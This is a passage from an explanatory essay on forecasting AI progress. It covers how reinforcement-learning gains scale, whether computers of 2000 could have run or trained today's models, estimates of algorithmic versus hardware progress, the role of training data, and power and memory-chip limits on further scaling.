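R₀ is the proportion at the start, R_max is the ceiling, C is the computation used, M is the amount of computation that brings half of the possible gain, and s determines how steep the curve is. If s were 1, nine times M would bring 90 per cent of the gain, and ninety-nine times M 99 per cent.

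The learning method limits how well a system can perform, however much computation it uses. In one experiment, a small technical change, calculating the network's last layer with more precise numbers, raised this limit from 52 to 61 per cent. A forecast based only on computing power would have missed this difference.

Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run and accurately predicted performance over the next 50,000. That is an extrapolation by a factor of two, whereas the laws for training on text hold over many orders of magnitude. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise finds that predictions in mathematics are very reliable up to twice the computation, but vary more in coding and planning. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) tested learning in Craftax, a video-game environment, and argues against expecting scaling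 laws in every environment. Forecasting is difficult partly because a model that learns from its own attempts keeps changing the data it learns from. Reinforcement learning has made computing capacity more useful for producing abilities people care about, but its results are so far harder to forecast than the loss on text.

### Modern models on the machines of 2000

Now that language models exist, we can apply the slow-running test in reverse by asking whether the computers of 2000 could have run them.

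EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98* describes how the company ran small language models in December 2024 on an old Pentium II computer it had bought for £118.88. Tom's Hardware gives the computer's clock speed as 350 MHz. It had 128 MB of memory, which was ordinary for a desktop in 2000.

| Model | Tokens per second | Time for 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 260,000 parameters | 39.31 | 2.5 seconds |
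| 15 million parameters | 1.03 | 1.6 minutes |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.0093 (estimate) | 3 hours |

The two small models write simple stories. Llama 3.2 can follow instructions and answer questions about a letter, which the dictation programs of 2000 could not do. However, EXO Labs ran only part of Llama 3.2, because the full model needs about eight times the computer's memory even at one byte per parameter. The company timed a part that fitted and allowed for the time needed to read the rest from disk. Many modern models can run with parameters read from disk because they use them in a fixed order.

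Models that come closer to fitting in such a machine are much weaker. SupraLabs published a user's report of running its 50-million-parameter model on a 1 GHz Athlon processor from about 2000. The model produced 1.3 tokens a second, and the user found it "somewhat silly and inconsistent". Willison (2024) quotes a programmer who ran a 360-million-parameter model on a laptop from about 2008 and thought the technology would have been worth billions of dollars when the laptop was new. Turing's billion bits would hold 250 million parameters at four bits each, which is between the sizes of these two models. Neither example shows that a model of that size could pass his test.

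ASCI White could have run something far better. A model of Chinchilla's size needs about 140 billion operations per token, so at peak speed the machine could have produced 88 tokens a second. Communication between its processors would have slowed it a great deal, but even at 1 per cent of that speed it could have produced almost one token a second. The parameters would have taken up only a few per cent of its memory.

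Training the 2012 image network took about 4.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Running the network on one picture takes 1.43 billion operations, according to Kris Yotam's wiki. Training takes about three times as many per picture, and the network saw 1.2 million pictures 90 times each. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The table shows how long training would have taken on ASCI White at its peak speed and on the 1,000-MIPS computer that a typical AI program had in 2000, assuming that one instruction counts as one FLOP and that there is enough memory.

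| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | ASCI White | 1,000-MIPS computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 image network | 4.6 × 10¹⁷ | 10 hours | 15 years |
| 7 billion parameters, 140 billion tokens | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 15 years | 190,000 years |
| Chinchilla | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1,500 years | 19 million years |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 50,000 years | 630 million years |

The fastest computer of 2000 could have trained the image network overnight, twelve years before it was trained, if somebody had assembled the photographs and known the right design. A typical laboratory could not have, so Moravec was right that researchers' own computers were a serious obstacle. Even the fastest machine was far too slow for language models. A laboratory that started training the 7-billion-parameter model on ASCI White in 2000 would have finished in 2015. If it had waited six years for a machine sixteen times as fast, it would have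 finished in 2007.

These results partly support McCarthy's view that old computers were fast enough. In 2000, ASCI White was fast enough for many abilities that no program then had. But the only known way to produce such programs required far more computation than any computer of the time could provide. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes 6 × N × D operations, while producing one token takes about 2 × N, so training takes 3 × D times as many operations as producing one token. For Chinchilla, that ratio is about 4 trillion. The slow-running test doesn't count the computation needed for training.

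Moravec's claim that researchers lacked the power to find good programs therefore looks much stronger than his claim that they already had good programs. But the 50,000 years is how long today's method would have taken on ASCI White, and other methods might have been faster. Brooks pointed out, in reply to a comment on his essay, that children learn in a few seconds many concepts that some networks need millions of examples to learn. Learning with much less computation must therefore be possible, at least for a system that starts with what a child's brain already has.

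## How much of the gain comes from machines and how much from methods

Since 2012, training methods have come to need less computation for the same result, so bigger machines account for only part of the recent gains. A forecast based on hardware can cover only that part, and several groups of researchers have tried to measure how large it is.

### Five fields that use ever more computing

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records of computing power and performance in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. In all five, performance rose roughly in line with the logarithm of computing power:

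performance = a + b × log₁₀(computing power).

Each tenfold increase therefore adds about the same amount, b, however much computing the field already uses.

| Field | Measure of performance | Gain from ten times the computing |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points |
| Weather | Error of the three-day temperature forecast | A third of a degree |
| Protein folding | Match with the real molecule, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points |
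| Oil exploration | BP's rate of successful drilling | 43 percentage points |

The figure for BP compares wells drilled in the same year. Oil also became harder to find as companies used up the easy sites, which lowered the success rate by 14 points a year. BP therefore needed about ten times as much computing every three years to keep its success rate from falling.

In the chess records from 1957 to 2019, programs gained 37.6 rating points a year, while the computing they used increased about 10⁸ times. Computing power grew by 38 per cent a year, or 0.14 orders of magnitude. At 242 points per order of magnitude, this growth accounts for 34 of the 37.6 points. Thompson and colleagues attribute 88 per cent of the variation in chess performance to computing power. Across the five fields, the share ranges from 49 to 94 per cent.

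These estimates of the machines' share may be too high. Chess programmers got faster machines and better methods over the same decades, so a statistical analysis can easily attribute to the machines some of the gain that came from methods. Hippke's tests of a modern chess program at the speeds of old computers suggest that methods account for more than 12 per cent of the gain.

Running old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones avoids this problem. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes such an experiment by Fichte, Hecher and Szeider. It used programs that decide whether any combination of yes-or-no choices satisfies a list of conditions, a typical case of combinatorial explosion. Programs from 2019 running on a computer from 1999 solved about as many problems as programs from the early 2000s running on a computer from 2019.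 Better methods had therefore contributed about as much as better hardware over those twenty years.

Ho and colleagues also cite a comparison of programs that find the best plan under given constraints. Between about 2001 and 2020, better hardware made these programs 20 times faster. Better methods sped them up by a further factor of 9 on the simpler problems, and by a factor of 50 on problems where some quantities must be whole numbers.

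### The estimate of three times a year

Researchers cannot repeat this swap with the largest language models, because training one with the methods of 2012 would cost too much. They instead estimate algorithmic efficiency from the models that companies and universities have already built. A new method that reaches the same performance with half the training compute is twice as efficient.

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown applied this definition to image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). By 2019, matching the 2012 image network took 44 times less compute than its designers had used, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. But the result depends on the target performance. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that an easy target makes methods look unimportant, because early networks could have reached it with a little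 more computation, while a hard target attributes almost all of the gain to methods, because early networks might have needed an absurd amount. Hernandez and Brown similarly thought that 44 could be far too low, because reaching the 2012 result with methods from a few years earlier might have taken an astronomical amount of computation.

For language models, Ho and colleagues used 231 models published between 2012 and 2023 and measured how well each predicted standard collections of text. They started from Hoffmann's formula for the loss, but assumed that better methods make a model behave as if it were larger and had learned from more data. A model with N parameters and D training tokens, published t years after the starting date, counts as having

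N × e^(gt) parameters and D × e^(ht) tokens,

where g and h are the yearly rates of improvement. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate g + h even if nobody buys a bigger machine. By their best estimate, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, which means that it fell 2.7-fold a year. People usually round this to three.

Ho and colleagues concluded that growth in compute had contributed even more than better methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient over the period, while compute rose by seven orders of magnitude. If each order of magnitude counts equally, methods account for about 38 per cent of the gain and machines for 62 per cent.

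The estimate has a serious weakness, which one of its own authors explains in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. It assumes that all laboratories are equally skilled at any given date. If laboratories with better methods also tend to have more compute, the calculation can't separate the two effects. Parker Whitfill, who raised this objection, argued that the true rate could be much higher or lower, perhaps as low as one-ninth of the estimate.

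### The estimates of 6 and 16 to 60 times a year

A later group had to deal with another problem, that language models soon get nearly everything right on any one test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5, at its highest setting for reasoning, scores 2.65. They then fitted

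capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is the value of extra compute and b the quality of the methods.

To find k, they needed models that differed in compute but not in methods or data. They had only twelve, from three generations of Meta's Llama models, and these gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

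e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) = 5.9, or about 6.

The estimated rate is very sensitive to k. The second generation of Llama models gives a k of 0.20 and a rate of improvement of a factor of about 4 a year, while the third gives a k of 0.12 and a factor of about 20. Including the statistical uncertainty, the range is a factor of 1 to 50 a year.

On these figures, the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 a year, and better methods account for 0.297 of that, or 54 per cent. But because k is uncertain, methods could plausibly have contributed anything from 0.1 to 0.5 a year, which is between about a fifth and nine tenths of the total.

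The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. For a given score on an index of ten tests, the analysis identifies the first model to reach it and each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. A line through these models shows how quickly the required compute falls. For models from 2023 to 2025, it fell by a factor of 16 a year at the median of several scores, and by a factor of nearly 60 in a weighted average.

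According to the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the compute needed to score 45 fell about 30,000-fold a year, while the compute needed to score 50 only halved. One cause of such a steep fall is that the first model to reach a score may have used far more compute than it needed. Grok 3 was the first to reach 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so with much less estimated compute about a week later, too soon for new methods to explain the difference. Removing Grok 3 and another large model from the data lowers the weighted average to 44-fold a year and leaves the median at 16-fold, so these two models do not fully explain the high result.

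| Estimate | Models | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023, trained to predict text | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.3 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Most capable models on 38 tests | 6 times | 1 to 50 times |
| MIRI, 2025 | 2023–2025, cheapest model to reach a score | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 times, around the author's own expectation of 20 |

The rates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's analysis measures how little compute others need to repeat what a leading company has done. Catching up tends to be faster than progress at the frontier because others already know the result is possible and can use the leading model to train their own, which is called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher model's ability but took 3 per cent as much compute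 to train. Analysts usually leave out the teacher's compute. A company that had to train both models would use 103 per cent as much compute as for the teacher alone, so distillation saves no compute for the first company to reach a new level of ability.

The 2024 study also covers only a model's basic training on text. Later models gained a good deal from reinforcement learning and from reasoning at length before they answer, and the later estimates include at least some of these gains. Reasoning makes training look more efficient because it shifts some of the computation from training to use. Companies may also have prepared recent models for the kinds of questions in the tests.

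*The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about 10 times a year for algorithmic progress, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three well-known lower estimates, all of 3 to 4 times a year, and argues that they measure different things. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence for that range than it appears.

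The forecast depends heavily on the rate chosen. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, an equally capable model would take about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP two years later. If it falls by a factor of 60 each year, the model would take less than 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 400 times less than at the slower rate.

### Better data

Even a tenfold gain in efficiency each year seems suspiciously fast. Epoch AI notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model should be about a million times more efficient. Their designs do not differ nearly enough to make this believable.

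Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that this progress comes mainly from better training data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while the newer Qwen3 was trained on vast amounts of mathematics, code and test questions that other models had generated. Llama 2 can probably reproduce more information from obscure 2008 forum posts, but tests don't cover that material. Part of the measured gain therefore comes from training models on what people want to test.

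Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared changes in data from 2019 to 2025 with changes in model design. The 2019 data was about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. A recent collection draws on the whole web and uses a trained program to predict which pages will improve a model. Patel and Han warn that it would be naive to conclude from their result that work on model design mattered much less.

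Gains from better data belong partly to methods and partly to machines. Somebody has to invent the filter that selects the data, but running it over the whole web takes a lot of computing, and so does having one model write exercises for another.

### Methods that need large machines

Gundlach and colleagues tested the methods directly by training small language models with and without various improvements made since 2012. Most of the changes saved less than half the compute, and all of them together made training 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. With generous allowances for changes they could not test, the total gain was under 100-fold, compared with 22,000-fold in the earlier estimate.

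They traced most of the missing gain to two changes whose value depends on the size of the machine. One is the move from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, to transformers. The other is following Hoffmann's advice on how to divide compute between model size and data.

A method can become more valuable with scale if it has a better exponent in its scaling law. Suppose that with training compute C, the reducible loss of the old method falls as C^(−p) and that of the new method as C^(−q), with q larger than p. To match the new method, the old one needs compute proportional to C^(q ÷ p), so the efficiency gain is proportional to

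C^(q ÷ p − 1).

If q is 25 per cent larger than p, for example, each thousandfold increase in compute makes the gain 5.6 times as large. In the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose from about 8 times to 29 times as they lowered the target loss. Extending the curves to the compute of 2023, they estimated that the first version of the transformer was 352 times as efficient as the LSTM. Hoffmann's advice multiplied efficiency by a further 3.7 and everything else by 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360 times. The transformer and Hoffmann's advice, the two changes whose benefit depends on scale, account for 88 per cent of this gain, measured in orders of magnitude.

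The figure of 3,360 is still 6.5 times too small to explain the whole 22,000. It also depends on a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the result is for more than 10²² FLOP. The small experiments are harder to dispute. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better methods may have brought only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that a decade of Moore's law would bring.

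*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a simple formula to show how this misleads people who divide up the credit. Suppose capability is

C = min(A, T) × T,

where T is training compute, A is the quality of the methods, and min(A, T) means the smaller of the two. If A stays at 10 while T rises from 5 to 10, capability rises from 25 to 100. An analyst who assumes that capability is simply methods times compute will divide one by the other and get 5 the first time and 10 the second. It will look as if methods became twice as good, although nobody invented anything.

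Whether a measurement shows any progress can depend on the model used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large transformers, each with the same added improvement, which halves the compute needed at any size. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but does not grow when measured against ordinary transformers, because they are always twice as efficient as those.

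Discovering methods takes computing power too. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, said that many changes "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Others may look useless until somebody tries them on a large machine. Moravec complained in the 1970s that slow machines kept him from trying promising ideas, and people at the leading companies now have a similar problem with far larger experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that researchers may have found methods suited to large machines because they had large machines. If hardware had stopped improving, they might have looked harder for methods that work well on small ones.

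### What developers add of their own

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, separated the techniques of individual companies from progress that everyone shares. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard set of multiple-choice questions. For each model, they fitted

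ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period + developer + remainder.

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which, unlike a percentage score, has no upper limit. The period term measures shared progress, the developer term measures a company's own techniques, and the remainder is specific to one model. Dividing any of these by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result gives the equivalent multiple of compute. Shared progress over the whole period is 0.69, equivalent to 7.5 times as much compute.

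Companies differed much more than this. Small developers needed 60 times as much compute as Microsoft to get the same results. Even within one company, models near the top of the efficiency range were about 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom. Methods mattered a great deal among small models. The compute that a major developer needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold, with about half of the gain coming from shared progress and half from the companies' own techniques.

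For the most capable models, by contrast, greater compute appears to account for more than the whole improvement. The log-odds rose by 2.5 between Llama 2, the best model in the first part of the period, and GPT-4.5, the best in the last. Greater compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the developers' own techniques 0.3, while GPT-4.5's unusual inefficiency subtracted 1.3.

OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute. Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which they admit is very uncertain. A commenter on MIRI's analysis puts it at about 2 × 10²⁶. With the lower number and everything else unchanged, the contribution of compute falls from 2.9 to 1.9, which is about three quarters of the improvement, and most of GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency disappears. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such estimates and still found compute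 to be the main cause of progress at the frontier. But they left out reasoning models, which produced much of the progress after 2024.

### GPT-5 and ARC-AGI-3

If training compute determined capability by itself, a model with less of it could not be much better than a model with more. GPT-5 seems to be such a case. In September 2025, researchers at Epoch AI judged that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for it than for GPT-4.5, which had come out six months earlier. Yet on the scale that Ho and colleagues built from 38 tests, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The gap of 0.56 is about a year of normal progress. With their average k, producing it by compute alone would have taken

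e^(0.56 ÷ 0.168) = 28 times as much.

This shows that training compute was not the only thing that mattered, but not that computation mattered less. GPT-5 got its score at the setting that lets it reason longest, so it used more computation for each answer. Epoch AI thinks there is some chance that OpenAI trained o3, a reasoning model from earlier in 2025, partly by distilling the larger GPT-4.5. If OpenAI did the same for GPT-5, some of the compute spent on a larger model also helped to produce GPT-5.

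A more recent and more dramatic comparison comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive puzzles without instructions, in which the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best leading model scored about 0.5 per cent. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the same standard conditions. On the same day it scored 99.9 per cent with added software that managed its working notes in a way OpenAI had designed. The model was the same, so the gain from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent came entirely from a method.

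The leading AI supercomputers have recently become about 1.6 times as fast every six months. A forecaster who knew only that would hardly have predicted a rise from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent. But nobody outside the companies has a reliable estimate of either model's training compute, and a company can increase its spending on one model much faster than hardware improves. Developers could also target this kind of puzzle once they had seen it. And because the puzzles take many steps, a moderate improvement at each step could have raised the score sharply. The result is evidence against forecasting abilities from hardware alone, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from machines and how much from methods.

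### Doubts about scaling current methods

Many researchers still doubt that more computing will be enough. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a panel's report on the future of AI research. Of the 475 people who answered the panel's survey, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence.

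This is close to McCarthy's 1976 remark to Moravec that existing ideas might fail even with a billion times the processing power. The survey is limited, though, because most respondents worked at universities, which cannot afford the largest models, and they answered before GPT-5 and the models of 2026 existed. The question also covered only current approaches, so a respondent could answer "very unlikely" and still expect general intelligence within ten years from a method not yet invented.

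Yann LeCun, who pioneered the kind of network that won the 2012 image competition, holds a stronger version of this view. In September 2026 he still said that large language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. He thinks a system trained to predict text lacks a good model of the physical world and cannot properly plan its actions. He wants researchers to build systems that learn, largely from video and other sensory data, to predict the consequences of actions without predicting every detail. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that works on this. LeCun does not deny that such systems will need a great deal of computing. Like Dreyfus, he objects to what the machine does with its capacity, but he does not share Dreyfus's view that digital computers are the wrong machines.

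### The case for further scaling

Doubts about scaling grew after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recalls that headlines had announced the end of scaling a few months earlier, and that the new model was widely considered disappointing. The article still argues that the race to train larger models is not over.

The test scores partly support this. If GPT-4.5 took about ten times the compute of GPT-4, the k of 0.168 implies a gain of 0.39. The actual gain was 0.49, which is about what scaling alone should have produced. GPT-4.5 disappointed because better methods should have added a further gain of more than 0.5 in the two years between the models, and most of that gain was missing.

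Supporters of scaling can also point out that sceptics keep having to change what they mean by "current approaches". When training on text alone seemed to be bringing smaller gains, companies turned to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. If the best methods show their advantage mainly on large machines, more computing power also makes it easier to find the next one. On this view, progress could continue even if sceptics are right that today's methods will not be enough.

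Ho and colleagues extended the trend on their scale by three years and got a score of about 4.4 by October 2028. They estimated that a model with this score could complete tasks that take a person about 17 weeks, based on how earlier scores matched the length of tasks that models could complete. Like Kahn and Wiener, they extended a steady trend, but theirs was in performance instead of hardware. They call the calculation naive and note that a slowdown in computing could make it wrong.

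### Power and memory chips

Electric power is one of the most likely causes of such a slowdown. Colossus drew about 300 megawatts in March 2025. Pilz and colleagues calculated that if the trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, roughly the output of nine large nuclear reactors. They doubted that a company could find that much power in one place, though it could spread the work over several sites.

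Memory chips are the other constraint. AI processors use stacks of fast memory that only a few companies can make, and making them takes about three times as much factory capacity per bit as ordinary memory. In October 2025 the Korean company SK Hynix, the largest producer, said customers had already claimed its entire output for 2026. Demand also rises when models reason at length, because the processor has to store more data for each conversation.

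Thompson and colleagues found a logarithmic relation between compute and performance, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount of performance. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, or tenfold every 20 months. At 50 per cent a year, the long-run rate that Nordhaus measured for computers in general, a tenfold increase takes almost six years. If compute for models grew only that fast, performance would improve less than a third as quickly, unless better methods made up the difference.

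If computing power grows more slowly, Mertens and colleagues expect that progress at the frontier could slow significantly. Gundlach and colleagues think methods would also improve more slowly, since the largest gains from methods have depended on growth in computing. Epoch AI is less certain, because capabilities had recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, probably thanks to better data. If developers can keep improving their data, a shortage of power or memory will slow progress less than one would expect from the figures for computing alone.
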